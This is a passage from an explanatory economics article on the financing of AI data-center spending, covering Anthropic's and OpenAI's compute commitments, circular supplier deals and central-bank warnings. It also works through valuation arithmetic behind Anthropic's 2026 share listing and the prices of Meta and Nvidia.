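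Managers may also overrate their own companies. Amodei said he had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He is a rival and offered no evidence. But even if each of the five hyperscalers has a sensible plan, those plans could assume market shares that the companies can't all reach.

Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the campaign group Open Markets Institute, interprets industry leaders' statements as early, veiled requests for a bailout. That is an inference about motives, and companies could want public support for other reasons. If managers did expect a rescue, they could invest with less confidence in AI than Wachter and Wachter's method implies, because taxpayers would cover some of the losses. Jessica Wachter said that the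 model leaves out the possibility of a bailout and that she would oppose one.

Some of these motives can reduce spending. Wachter and Wachter point out that cautious managers, or managers who want a quiet life, may invest too little, and that a company with monopoly power may restrict capacity to keep prices high.

### The case for spending more

Jassy's letter gives the most direct evidence that demand exceeds capacity. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and is earning revenue from new capacity as fast as it can install it. Two large customers asked to buy all of the 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, and Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Customers had already committed to a substantial part of the AWS capacity that Amazon was paying for in 2026, including OpenAI, which committed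 more than $100 billion.

A company that runs short of capacity can lose more than the immediate sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes both the risk of overbuilding and the risk that users will leave for competitors, including Chinese ones. How much spare capacity a company should build depends on its margins. For each $4 million it spends on chips, the invented cloud company collects $5.7 million after running costs if it rents them out, and loses the $4 million if they stand idle. It should buy them only if the chance of renting them out is above 70%, or 93% if investors require a 10% return.

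An AI developer's position is different. In Amodei's example, each $1 of computing that serves customers brings in $3 of revenue, so extra computing is worth reserving if the chance of selling its output is more than one in three. The developer can also use unsold computing for research. This helps explain why developers are eager to sign contracts and why cloud companies want commitments from customers before building. Pichai's claim about underinvesting holds for a cloud company only if a customer it turns away takes a lot of future business elsewhere.

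AI research could also make extra computing far more valuable. Amodei expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners within a few years, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, argued to him that a company with such systems should want as much computing as it could get. Even if outside firms were slow to buy, the systems could work on improving AI, and those improvements would speed up the next round of research.

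Amodei replied that progress rises with the logarithm of computing, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain. Raising the share of computing spent on research from 50% to 70% is a 1.4-fold increase, which brings only about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase. He also said that a company that ordered trillions of dollars of computing could go bankrupt if the breakthrough came a year late. Patel answered that a smaller gain still matters if a competitor is getting it. His case is strongest if AI researchers can find better methods, which would make every unit of computing more productive.

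### If the revenue comes late

People who expect slower progress doubt that enough revenue will arrive in time. The economist Servaas Storm argues that AI's effect on productivity will be disappointing and that the boom can't last, even if energy costs and interest rates don't rise (Storm 2026, in *Russell's Teapot*). He also says AI firms can't recover their rising costs, though Anthropic has since come close to breaking even.

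Another sceptic, Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, said in 2024 that AI was a very expensive way to replace low-wage work. The price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year, which weakens his objection about cost. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes a view that large economy-wide gains are hard to get from the tasks current models are meant to perform. Data centers ordered now will mostly run later models, so that argument depends on how much models improve.

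Slow adoption alone could make the spending a mistake, even if the technology improves quickly. Amodei thought trillions of dollars of revenue might come one or two years after AI reached the level of a Nobel Prize winner, or possibly as many as five. He compared the delay to the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, which existed long before most people could get one.

The table uses the capital-charge formula to show how much a delay costs on the $755 billion outlay, assuming chips that last five years, a 10% return, and no revenue until the delay ends.

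| Delay before revenue starts | Years left to earn | Yearly revenue needed to cover capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $199 billion |
| One year | 4 | $262 billion |
| Two years | 3 | $367 billion |

A two-year delay raises the required revenue by 84%. The companies would also have to earn that revenue from older chips, at prices set by competitors with newer ones.

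## Who finances the spending and who bears the losses

Suppose a data center costs $100 million and, because customers arrive late, brings in only $60 million after running costs. Who bears the $40 million loss depends on how the owner raised the money. The table compares four ways of financing the same data center, leaving out interest.

| How the owner paid | Owner loses | Lenders lose | Guarantor loses | Tenant loses |
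|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cash | $40 million | – | – | – |
| $20 million of its own and an $80 million loan, repayable only from the data center's income | $20 million | $20 million | – | – |
| The same loan, with a large technology company's guarantee | $20 million | none | $20 million | – |
| The same loan, with a tenant who must pay full rent whether or not it needs the space | none | none | – | $40 million |

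The last row holds only while the tenant can pay. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the owner and the lenders bear the loss instead. Borrowing also spreads the damage, because a lender that loses money on one data center may stop lending to other companies.

### Cash flow and bonds

Hyperscalers have paid for most of the boom out of their own profits, and little of that money is left. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a firm that analyzes technology shares, expected the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). His spending forecast looks low, since the four plan well over $700 billion for 2026 alone and analysts expect about $1 trillion in 2027. Oracle already spends far more cash than it generates, and Rogelberg put its cash flow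 at negative $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026.

Companies with good credit can cover the difference by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The five hyperscalers sold $121 billion of them in 2025, four times their average over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America analysis that Rogelberg cites. The Bank of England's estimate for 2026 is more than $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with strong credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The $305 billion is roughly a third of hyperscalers' capital spending this year.

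The bonds carry little risk for most of these companies. At 5% interest, $50 billion of bonds costs $2.5 billion a year, and Google Cloud alone earned more than four times that in one quarter. Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and much less profit from other businesses to repay it.

### Leases and separate companies

Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet when the landlord hands over the building or the machines. A company that has signed leases on data centers still under construction has therefore committed to pay much more than its balance sheet shows. Oracle had $260 billion of such leases, twice its reported debt. Anthropic had $321.4 billion at the end of June, according to Global Data Center Hub, which says some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years and its chip leases for five. Anthropic will have to refill those sites with new chips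 several times or pay for power it can't use.

Companies can also avoid borrowing directly by using a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one set of assets and borrows against them. Cape Fear Advisors pieced together an example from several companies' filings. A vehicle bought AI chips that Google designed and leased them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Anthropic owes only rent, and Broadcom pays nothing on the guarantee unless the rent stops. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release about the deal but called it "a customer" in its regulatory filing, so an investor who read only the filing couldn't have known that the loan depended on Anthropic's ability to pay.

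The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and commitments slightly exceed $4 trillion. The total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to existing debt (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*). These obligations are very different, because a company has to repay a bond in any case but pays on a guarantee only if somebody else defaults.

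### Private credit and share sales

Private credit is money that investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. Apollo and Blackstone, two of the largest managers of such funds, took part in the $35 billion chip financing. Forkast, a trade publication and a weaker source, reports that Anthropic has $71 billion of chip-lease debt through vehicles the two firms arranged. Private loans are rarely traded, so outsiders have no daily market price to help them tell when a borrower is in trouble.

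AI developers have relied more on selling shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to Tully. For its stock-market debut in November, it offered 825 million shares, worth about $68 billion at the final price of $83, and arranged a separate $26 billion placement. Some of the $68 billion may have gone to existing shareholders who were selling. Shareholders can lose their whole investment, but the company never has to repay them, so a share sale can't cause a default.

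### Anthropic's purchase commitments

Tully counted seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion in Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the largest service agreements.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
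| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic buys $10 billion less from Google than it promised, it generally has to pay Google the $10 billion anyway. The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, but it could leave them by mid-2027. It would then pay at most about $22 billion from December onward instead of the full $120.5 billion, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the machines.

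Most of the other firm commitments are equipment leases tied to Broadcom. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, put them at $161.2 billion in a September draft. With the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, they total $431 billion, close to Tully's figure.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $518 billion to $901 billion, mainly because the company kept signing contracts and amending its prospectus.

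| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Dina, relaying Reuters on the September draft | six partners; about 80% hard to cancel |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, on the October 26 prospectus | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully, on the same prospectus | seven service agreements and equipment leases |
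| up to $750 billion | Parekh (2026), in *AI*, on an October draft | includes up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, on the November 2 amendment | purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), on the November 10 amendment | an update of the previous figure |

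Between the September draft and the October prospectus, the SpaceX contracts grew from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and Microsoft's minimum from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic left the later capacity, which uses Google's chips, out of its table of contractual commitments because the cost depends on delivery and price. Adding that capacity to the $630 billion gives $755 billion to $780 billion, which explains totals of $750 billion to $800 billion.

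The November figures are the most complete. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled, which leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments.

The timing of Anthropic's computing payments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first 12 months, payments would average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. At that rate, Anthropic would need about $234 billion in yearly revenue, nearly three times its October run-rate, to keep computing costs at half of revenue.

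Revenue has been growing quickly enough to make that possible. If it instead stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, the computing bill would exceed sales by about $49 billion a year. The $122 billion of cash Anthropic held before its debut would then cover the gap for about two and a half years, not counting staff costs. Anthropic could make the cash last longer by canceling the commitments it is free to cancel.

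Anthropic's customers have fewer obligations than it does and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei told an audience in December 2025 that he plans for this risk by assuming growth near the 10th percentile, a level he thinks Anthropic has a 90% chance of beating.

### OpenAI and the clouds' order books

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine because it has no public prospectus. Rogelberg mentions a $300 billion agreement with Oracle, and Amazon has reported a commitment from OpenAI of more than $100 billion. If the Oracle contract runs for five years, it would cost an average of $60 billion a year, compared with the revenue of about $35 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026. Outsiders don't know how much of the contract OpenAI could cancel.

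A cloud company that signs such a contract adds it to its backlog, the sales it has agreed but not yet delivered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments put $276.2 billion into the backlogs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, using Google's slightly higher November minimum. Cloud companies cite growing backlogs as evidence of demand, but a backlog only records the developer's promise to pay, so it is only as reliable as the developer's ability to pay. The cash arrives only as the cloud company delivers the capacity.

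A few customers dominate these backlogs. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or about $280 billion. With the Oracle and Amazon contracts, OpenAI's commitments total about $680 billion, roughly 19 times its expected 2026 revenue.

The technology writer Ed Zitron, whom Rogelberg quotes, argues that Oracle's survival depends on OpenAI keeping its promise. Oracle does depend on OpenAI, but it could rent the machines to other customers, and in late 2026 it was re-renting old chips at a profit. It would struggle to find those customers if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

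### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer that spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is a well-documented example. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Zinner reports that Amazon also bought about $5.0 billion of Anthropic shares under an April 2026 agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

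If Amazon pays everything it has promised, its $28 billion will equal about a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Amazon would record all $110 billion as cloud revenue.

Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases, usually without harm. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers, who repay out of their wages. But supplier finance inflates apparent demand when the customer has little income of its own. Suppose a chipmaker invests $80 million in a startup that buys $100 million of its chips and collects $5 million a year from users. The chipmaker reports $100 million of sales, but only $20 million came from anyone else, and the startup can't order again without another investment. In the 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent to customers that also had little income.

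By this test, Anthropic's purchases have become less circular. Zinner reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, so investors, including Amazon, were covering at least half of the bill. A year later the cost was 55% of revenue, so customers' payments could cover it.

Broadcom's deal looks more worrying. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that Anthropic can use to pay its chip rent. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so if Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with the notes, it would owe $1.54 billion after five years. Broadcom itself leases equipment to Anthropic, so it could be collecting rent with money it had lent to Anthropic. A company with plenty of cash has little reason to borrow on those terms, so heavy use of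 the notes would be a better warning sign than their existence.

Some of the other backup money might not be available when Anthropic needed it most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, none of which Anthropic had drawn by the end of June, but Google can defer the part that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets.

### The central banks' warnings

The Bank for International Settlements warned in its June 2026 annual report that hyperscalers' investment was outrunning their earnings and free cash flow. The report, as quoted by Rogelberg, said disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and turn the boom into a long investment slump. If hyperscalers cut spending, companies along the supply chain would lose the revenue they use to repay their own debts.

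The Bank of England was already concerned about borrowing in December 2025, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged it increasingly likely that stress in one area would spread to others. The Bank also thinks this borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, governments and households are already paying for part of the boom, even if every data center turns out to be profitable.

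There are counterarguments to these warnings, including two from the central banks themselves. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements had earlier called the risks to the wider economy moderate. The Bank of England found that recent market swings had spread little and that Britain's financial system had coped well. Companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one November week, then partly recovered. This is reassuring about falls in share prices, but it doesn't show how the financial system would handle losses on the debt, because no large borrower stopped paying.

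The cloud companies reply that customers are waiting for capacity and have signed contracts for it. This is a good answer for the next year or two but a weaker one for the 2030s, because much of the contracted money is due from two developers that don't yet earn enough to pay it.

### If revenue comes late

Neoclouds would probably fail first, because they borrow heavily and have few customers. Suppose one buys $100 million of chips using an $80 million loan at 10% over five years, so it owes $21.1 million a year. If rent brings in $28 million a year after running costs, a one-quarter fall in that income would leave it unable to make the payment. A hyperscaler that had paid cash for the same chips would earn a poor return but stay in business.

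The neocloud's lenders could then seize the chips, but would be selling them at the same time as other lenders, in a market with too much computing capacity. In the example, the borrower would still owe about $67 million after the first year. If the chips sold for $40 million, the lenders would lose about $27 million. Lenders with a guarantee from a company such as Broadcom are much safer, since Broadcom has other customers and profits.

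Chipmakers keep the money customers have already paid for chips. Their losses would come from a drop in new orders, which could be sudden because a buyer with enough chips may buy none for a year. Broadcom might also have to honor its guarantee and write off notes that Anthropic couldn't repay.

If the spending doesn't pay off, shareholders would lose the most in total, because share prices depend on profits many years ahead and nobody has promised to repay them. Alphabet and Microsoft shareholders would still own a profitable business, but shareholders in an AI developer with large spending commitments could lose everything. Before that happened at Anthropic, its suppliers would have reason to renegotiate, since a bankrupt customer would pay them less than one with a smaller bill.

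Many of the savers whose money is in these shares and loans never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds and index funds hold shares in the hyperscalers, and bond funds hold their debt. According to Cape Fear Advisors, mutual funds from Fidelity and T. Rowe Price held stakes in Anthropic before its debut. Athene, an Apollo-owned insurer that sells retirement annuities, disclosed the $35 billion chip financing in its filings, so it may hold some of that debt. A fall in share prices would reduce the value of an index fund at once, but Athene's annuity holders would lose money only if its losses exceeded the capital it keeps to absorb them.

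## Working out what a valuation assumes

Shareholders have paid for profits that AI companies haven't earned yet. An analyst can estimate how much profit they have paid for by calculating the revenue that would justify the share price.

### Discounting future cash

A company is worth the cash it will be able to pay its shareholders in all future years, with distant years counting for less. An investor who wants 10% a year would pay $100 today for $110 next year, or for $121 the year after. Adding up all the years gives

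value = C₁ / (1 + r) + C₂ / (1 + r)² + C₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

where C₁ is the cash in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and so on, and r is the return the investor requires. If the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, the sum reduces to

value = C₁ / (r − g)

The seller of the invented AI assistant makes a profit of $360,000 a year. If that profit never grew and all of it went to shareholders, the company would be worth $3.6 million to investors who want a 10% return. Investors valued it at $20 million, so they must expect profit to grow by 8.2% a year forever, or much faster for a while and then more slowly.

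The required return depends on what investors can earn elsewhere. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A required return of 10% therefore includes about five percentage points for the risk of owning shares.

### Running the calculation backwards

Nobody can forecast a young company's cash for decades ahead, and small changes in g move the answer a lot. The reverse calculation starts from the price, which is known. Suppose investors value a company at $1.5 trillion, it pays no dividends, and they want 10% a year for five years:

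- $1.5 trillion × 1.10⁵ = $2.42 trillion, the value the company must reach
- $2.42 trillion ÷ 25 = $97 billion of yearly profit, if investors then pay 25 times earnings
- $97 billion ÷ 0.25 = $387 billion of yearly revenue, if the company keeps 25% of revenue as profit after tax

The multiple of 25 covers all the years after the fifth. By the formula above, it implies that profit keeps growing by about 5.8% a year forever and that shareholders receive all of it. Few large companies could manage that, so in practice the multiple implies some more years of fast growth followed by slower growth.

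The next table changes the assumptions. The last column shows the growth needed from Anthropic's October run-rate of $81 billion.

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, 25 times earnings, 25% margin | $387 billion | 37% |
| Margin of 15% | $644 billion | 51% |
| Margin of 40% | $242 billion | 24% |
| 20 times earnings | $483 billion | 43% |
| 30 times earnings | $322 billion | 32% |
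| Three years | $319 billion | 58% |
| Ten years | $623 billion | 23% |
| Margin of 15% and 20 times earnings | $805 billion | 58% |
| Margin of 35% and 30 times earnings | $230 billion | 23% |

The same price can therefore imply $230 billion or $805 billion of revenue, depending on the margin and multiple. Anyone who quotes a single revenue figure has chosen both, so a reader should ask what values they used.

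Issuing new shares raises the required value and revenue further. If the company issued 3% more shares each year to pay its staff, it would have to be worth $2.8 trillion after five years for each share to return 10%, and it would need $448 billion of revenue.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on November 18, 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that it sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. At $83 each, they raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to its co-founders. The banks also sold extra shares under an option for up to 147 million more. Those shares and a private placement brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

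The table applies the base assumptions (five years, a 10% return, 25 times earnings and a 25% margin) to each price. The first close comes from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and the lowest from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

| | Share price | Value of the company | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, November 18 | $83 | $1.49 trillion | $384 billion |
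| Opening price, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.00 trillion | $516 billion |
| First close, November 19 | about $97 | $1.74 trillion | $449 billion |
| Lowest close, November 24 | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion | $379 billion |
| Close on December 3 | $121.04 | $2.17 trillion | $560 billion |

In the six trading days to December 3, the annual revenue needed to justify Anthropic's share price rose by about $180 billion, more than twice the company's current sales. The next morning the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening, TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reported. At $114.44 a share, the company was worth about $2.05 trillion.

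Published values for the same day can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they use different share counts. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put the company's value at $1.58 trillion on December 3, which implies about 13 billion shares. The table uses about 18 billion, the "fully diluted" count behind the $1.49 trillion value in Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). A fully diluted count includes shares that staff and investors have a right to receive but don't yet hold. It is better for this calculation because those people will share in future profits.

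Some of what buyers paid for is cash. Anthropic held $122 billion before the listing and raised up to $118 billion for itself, so at the IPO price the business without its cash was worth about $1.25 trillion and would need only $322 billion of revenue. This lower revenue figure applies only if Anthropic keeps the cash, but it has promised to spend far more than that on computing.

The revenue that the IPO price assumes looks within reach, since Anthropic's sales grew 47% in the third quarter alone. The 25% margin is harder to achieve. If computing kept taking half of revenue and tax took 21% of profit, Anthropic would have to limit spending on staff and everything else to about 18% of revenue. In the third quarter those other costs took about 45% of revenue, and a quarter of them came from the non-cash charge for matching donations.

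Buyers also have to assume that the company's profit will go to them. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so it may weigh its mission against its shareholders' interests. Dina quotes Anthropic's prospectus as advising buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms".

### PitchBook's estimate

In June, when private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Rolfes (2026) ran a similar calculation in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook. He required a 12% return and assumed that cash flow would grow 3% a year after 2030. With those assumptions, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If free cash flow were 30% to 35% of revenue, that would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, about seven to nine times the $50 billion a year the company then expected to reach by the end of June.

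The base assumptions above would require only about $226 billion by 2030 at the same price. Most of the difference comes from the multiple, because a 12% return and 3% growth make a company worth only about 11 times its yearly cash flow. Scaled up to the IPO price, Rolfes' method requires $530 billion to $695 billion in 2030, and at the December 3 price, roughly $780 billion to $1 trillion.

His most optimistic case valued the company at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, a range that includes the IPO price but not the December one. His June figures, however, put 2026 revenue at $35 billion to $44 billion, which was too low, since Anthropic is on course for $50 billion or more. Constantin cites a much more pessimistic October estimate by the research firm New Constructs that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, a tenth of the IPO price.

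### Meta and Nvidia

Meta was worth $1.63 trillion on December 3, according to MarketWatch. For an investor to earn 10% a year, it would have to be worth $2.63 trillion in five years, which at 25 times earnings means $105 billion of yearly profit. Meta reported a profit of about $60 billion on revenue of about $201 billion in 2025. At the same 30% margin, it would need $350 billion of revenue by 2031, or growth of just under 10% a year.

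Buyers of Meta's shares are therefore assuming that its existing profit will nearly double, while buyers of Anthropic's are assuming that a company near break-even will earn as much or more. However, 25 times earnings looks generous for Meta, because its capital spending, about $140 billion in 2026, will keep its free cash flow far below its reported profit until that spending slows.

For Nvidia the main uncertainty is how long present profits will last. Its operating income is running at about $310 billion a year, or roughly $260 billion if tax takes a sixth. The steady-growth formula gives these values at a 10% return:

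| What happens to Nvidia's profit | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| Grows 5% a year | $5.2 trillion |
| Stays level | $2.6 trillion |
| Shrinks 20% a year | $0.9 trillion |

A price-earnings ratio that looks low can thus still be too high for a company that sells equipment during a construction boom.

### High prices without a mistake

A price can be reasonable even if it is far above anything the company is likely to earn. Suppose investors think a company has a 10% chance of being worth $15 trillion in five years, a 40% chance of $2 trillion and a 50% chance of $200 billion. The average is $2.4 trillion, so investors who want an expected return of 10% a year would pay about $1.5 trillion today. They would have a 90% chance of earning less than 10% a year, including a 50% chance of losing 87% of their money. If they lost that much, people would later call the price a bubble.

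Prices like this also move a lot on little news. If investors cut the chance of the $15 trillion outcome from 10% to 5% and raised the chance of the $2 trillion outcome by the same five percentage points, the company's value today would fall by 27%.

Uncertainty about growth has a similar effect. Suppose a company will pay investors $10 next year and 5% more each year after that. If they require a 10% return, it is worth $200. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the company is worth $125 at the lower rate and $500 at the higher one, which averages about $313. Expected growth is still 5%, but the uncertainty has raised the company's value by more than half.

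### Pástor and Veronesi's model

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2009) uses uncertainty to explain why the shares of new-technology firms tend to soar and then crash. In its model, a small new sector uses the technology alongside a large old economy. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, and investors learn by watching the small sector. The whole economy can later switch to the technology, but the switch is costly and irreversible.

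While the sector is small, its failure would barely affect anyone's income, so investors accept a modest return for the risk. As a general switch becomes likely, everyone's income starts to depend on the technology, and investors demand a higher return for holding it. That lowers share prices even when the technology is succeeding. An invented firm whose profit grows 5% a year shows the sequence:

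| Stage | Next year's expected profit | Required return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sector is small | $10 | 8% | $333 |
| Early results are good | $14 | 8% | $467 |
| The whole economy is switching | $14 | 11% | $233 |

The value rises by 40% and then halves, although nobody has made an error and the expected profit never fell. Investors can't profit from knowing the pattern, because they don't know in advance whether early results will be good enough for the economy to switch. If results were poor, the shares would fall because expected profit would fall. Pástor and Veronesi found the evidence from early American railroads and internet shares consistent with their model.

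AI seems to be somewhere between the last two stages. AI shares now make up enough of the market for their risk to affect almost every investor. On December 4, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% even though more of its stocks rose than fell (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). But most firms still use AI lightly. If the model is right, AI shares could fall further as firms come to depend on AI, even if the technology works well.

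The size of the fall depends on how much the required return rises. If it rose only from 8% to 9%, the firm in the table would lose a quarter of its value instead of half. The December 4 sell-off also fits the model poorly. It followed news about particular companies (reports about OpenAI's revenue and a delay in Nvidia's quarterly filing) rather than news about the risk of economy-wide AI adoption.

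### Mistakes that raise prices

Investors may assume that recent growth will continue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would reach $1.5 trillion a year within two years. But growth can stop quickly. OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter, according to Xinhua. Forecasts of slower AI revenue growth have mostly been wrong so far, so extrapolating hasn't been foolish, but rising share prices can also push prices higher still. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), found that surveyed investors expect the highest returns after share prices have risen, when later returns tend to be low.

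Pessimists may also have trouble acting on their views. To bet against a share, an investor usually sells it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back at a lower price. Lenders charge a fee and can demand the share back, and the potential loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is hard, optimists set the price.

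Suppose ten investors value a share at $20, $30, $40 and so on up to $110, and each can buy one share. If three shares are on sale, the three investors who value them most buy them, and the price can be as high as $90, although the average valuation is $65. If pessimists could borrow those three shares and sell them again, investors would have to buy six in total, and the price would fall to about $60. If eight shares were on sale instead of three, with no borrowing, the price would fall to $40.

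Anthropic sold about 6% of its fully diluted shares, including the banks' extra shares, so a small group of keen buyers could have set the price. Stan quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, though he has shares of his own company to sell. Dina reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. That is weak evidence of demand, because investors who expect to get only part of their order often ask for more than they want, and the shares were below the IPO price within a week.

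Pessimists could also trade on their view. Four days after the debut, traders had exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts by noon, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Some options pay out when a share falls, so investors can use them to bet against a company without borrowing its shares.

### Telling the explanations apart

A crash doesn't prove that the earlier valuations were unreasonable, because a bet with a small chance of a large payoff can be sensible and still usually fail. Showing whether buyers of new-technology shares earn a normal return on average would take data on many companies, and there have been only a few booms to compare.

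The clearest evidence of a mistake is two prices that can't both be right. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it traded at $82. Uncertainty about Palm's future can't explain that gap, because it affected both prices equally. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explained in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that investors who spotted the error could hardly find Palm shares to borrow and sell short.

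An analyst could watch what happens to the price of AI shares when their supply changes and the outlook for profits doesn't. Anthropic's staff can now begin to sell their shares, and a lasting drop when many of them sell would suggest that scarcity had held the price up. Demand will change too, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21 and funds that copy the index must buy its shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relays an estimate of this buying that would amount to about 50 million shares, or 4% of those sold in the IPO. The shares rose about 2% after the announcement. If they lose that gain once the funds have bought, the buying probably caused it, rather than news about profits.

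Other tests concern beliefs and risk. If a small chance of an enormous outcome explains the price, options that pay only at very high share prices should be expensive. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares should move increasingly with the rest of the market as AI spreads, and prices should fall without cuts in profit forecasts. If investors are extrapolating from past returns, surveys should show them expecting the highest returns just after prices have jumped.

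The swings in Anthropic's share price during its first two weeks of trading look more like the effect of few shares and uncertain buyers than of news. Inquisitr reported that nobody could immediately explain the 13% drop on November 24, and by December 3 the shares had gained nearly 50% from that day's close. The swings don't show whether a $1.5 trillion valuation is too high.

### What users gain

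Even a correct share price measures only shareholders' profit, not what users gain, and competition can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a rival forces the company in the base calculation to cut its prices by 15%, while its sales volume and costs stay the same. Ignoring tax, its revenue falls from $387 billion to $329 billion and its profit from $97 billion to $39 billion. If it is still valued at 25 times earnings, the company loses 60% of its value, while its customers save $58 billion a year.

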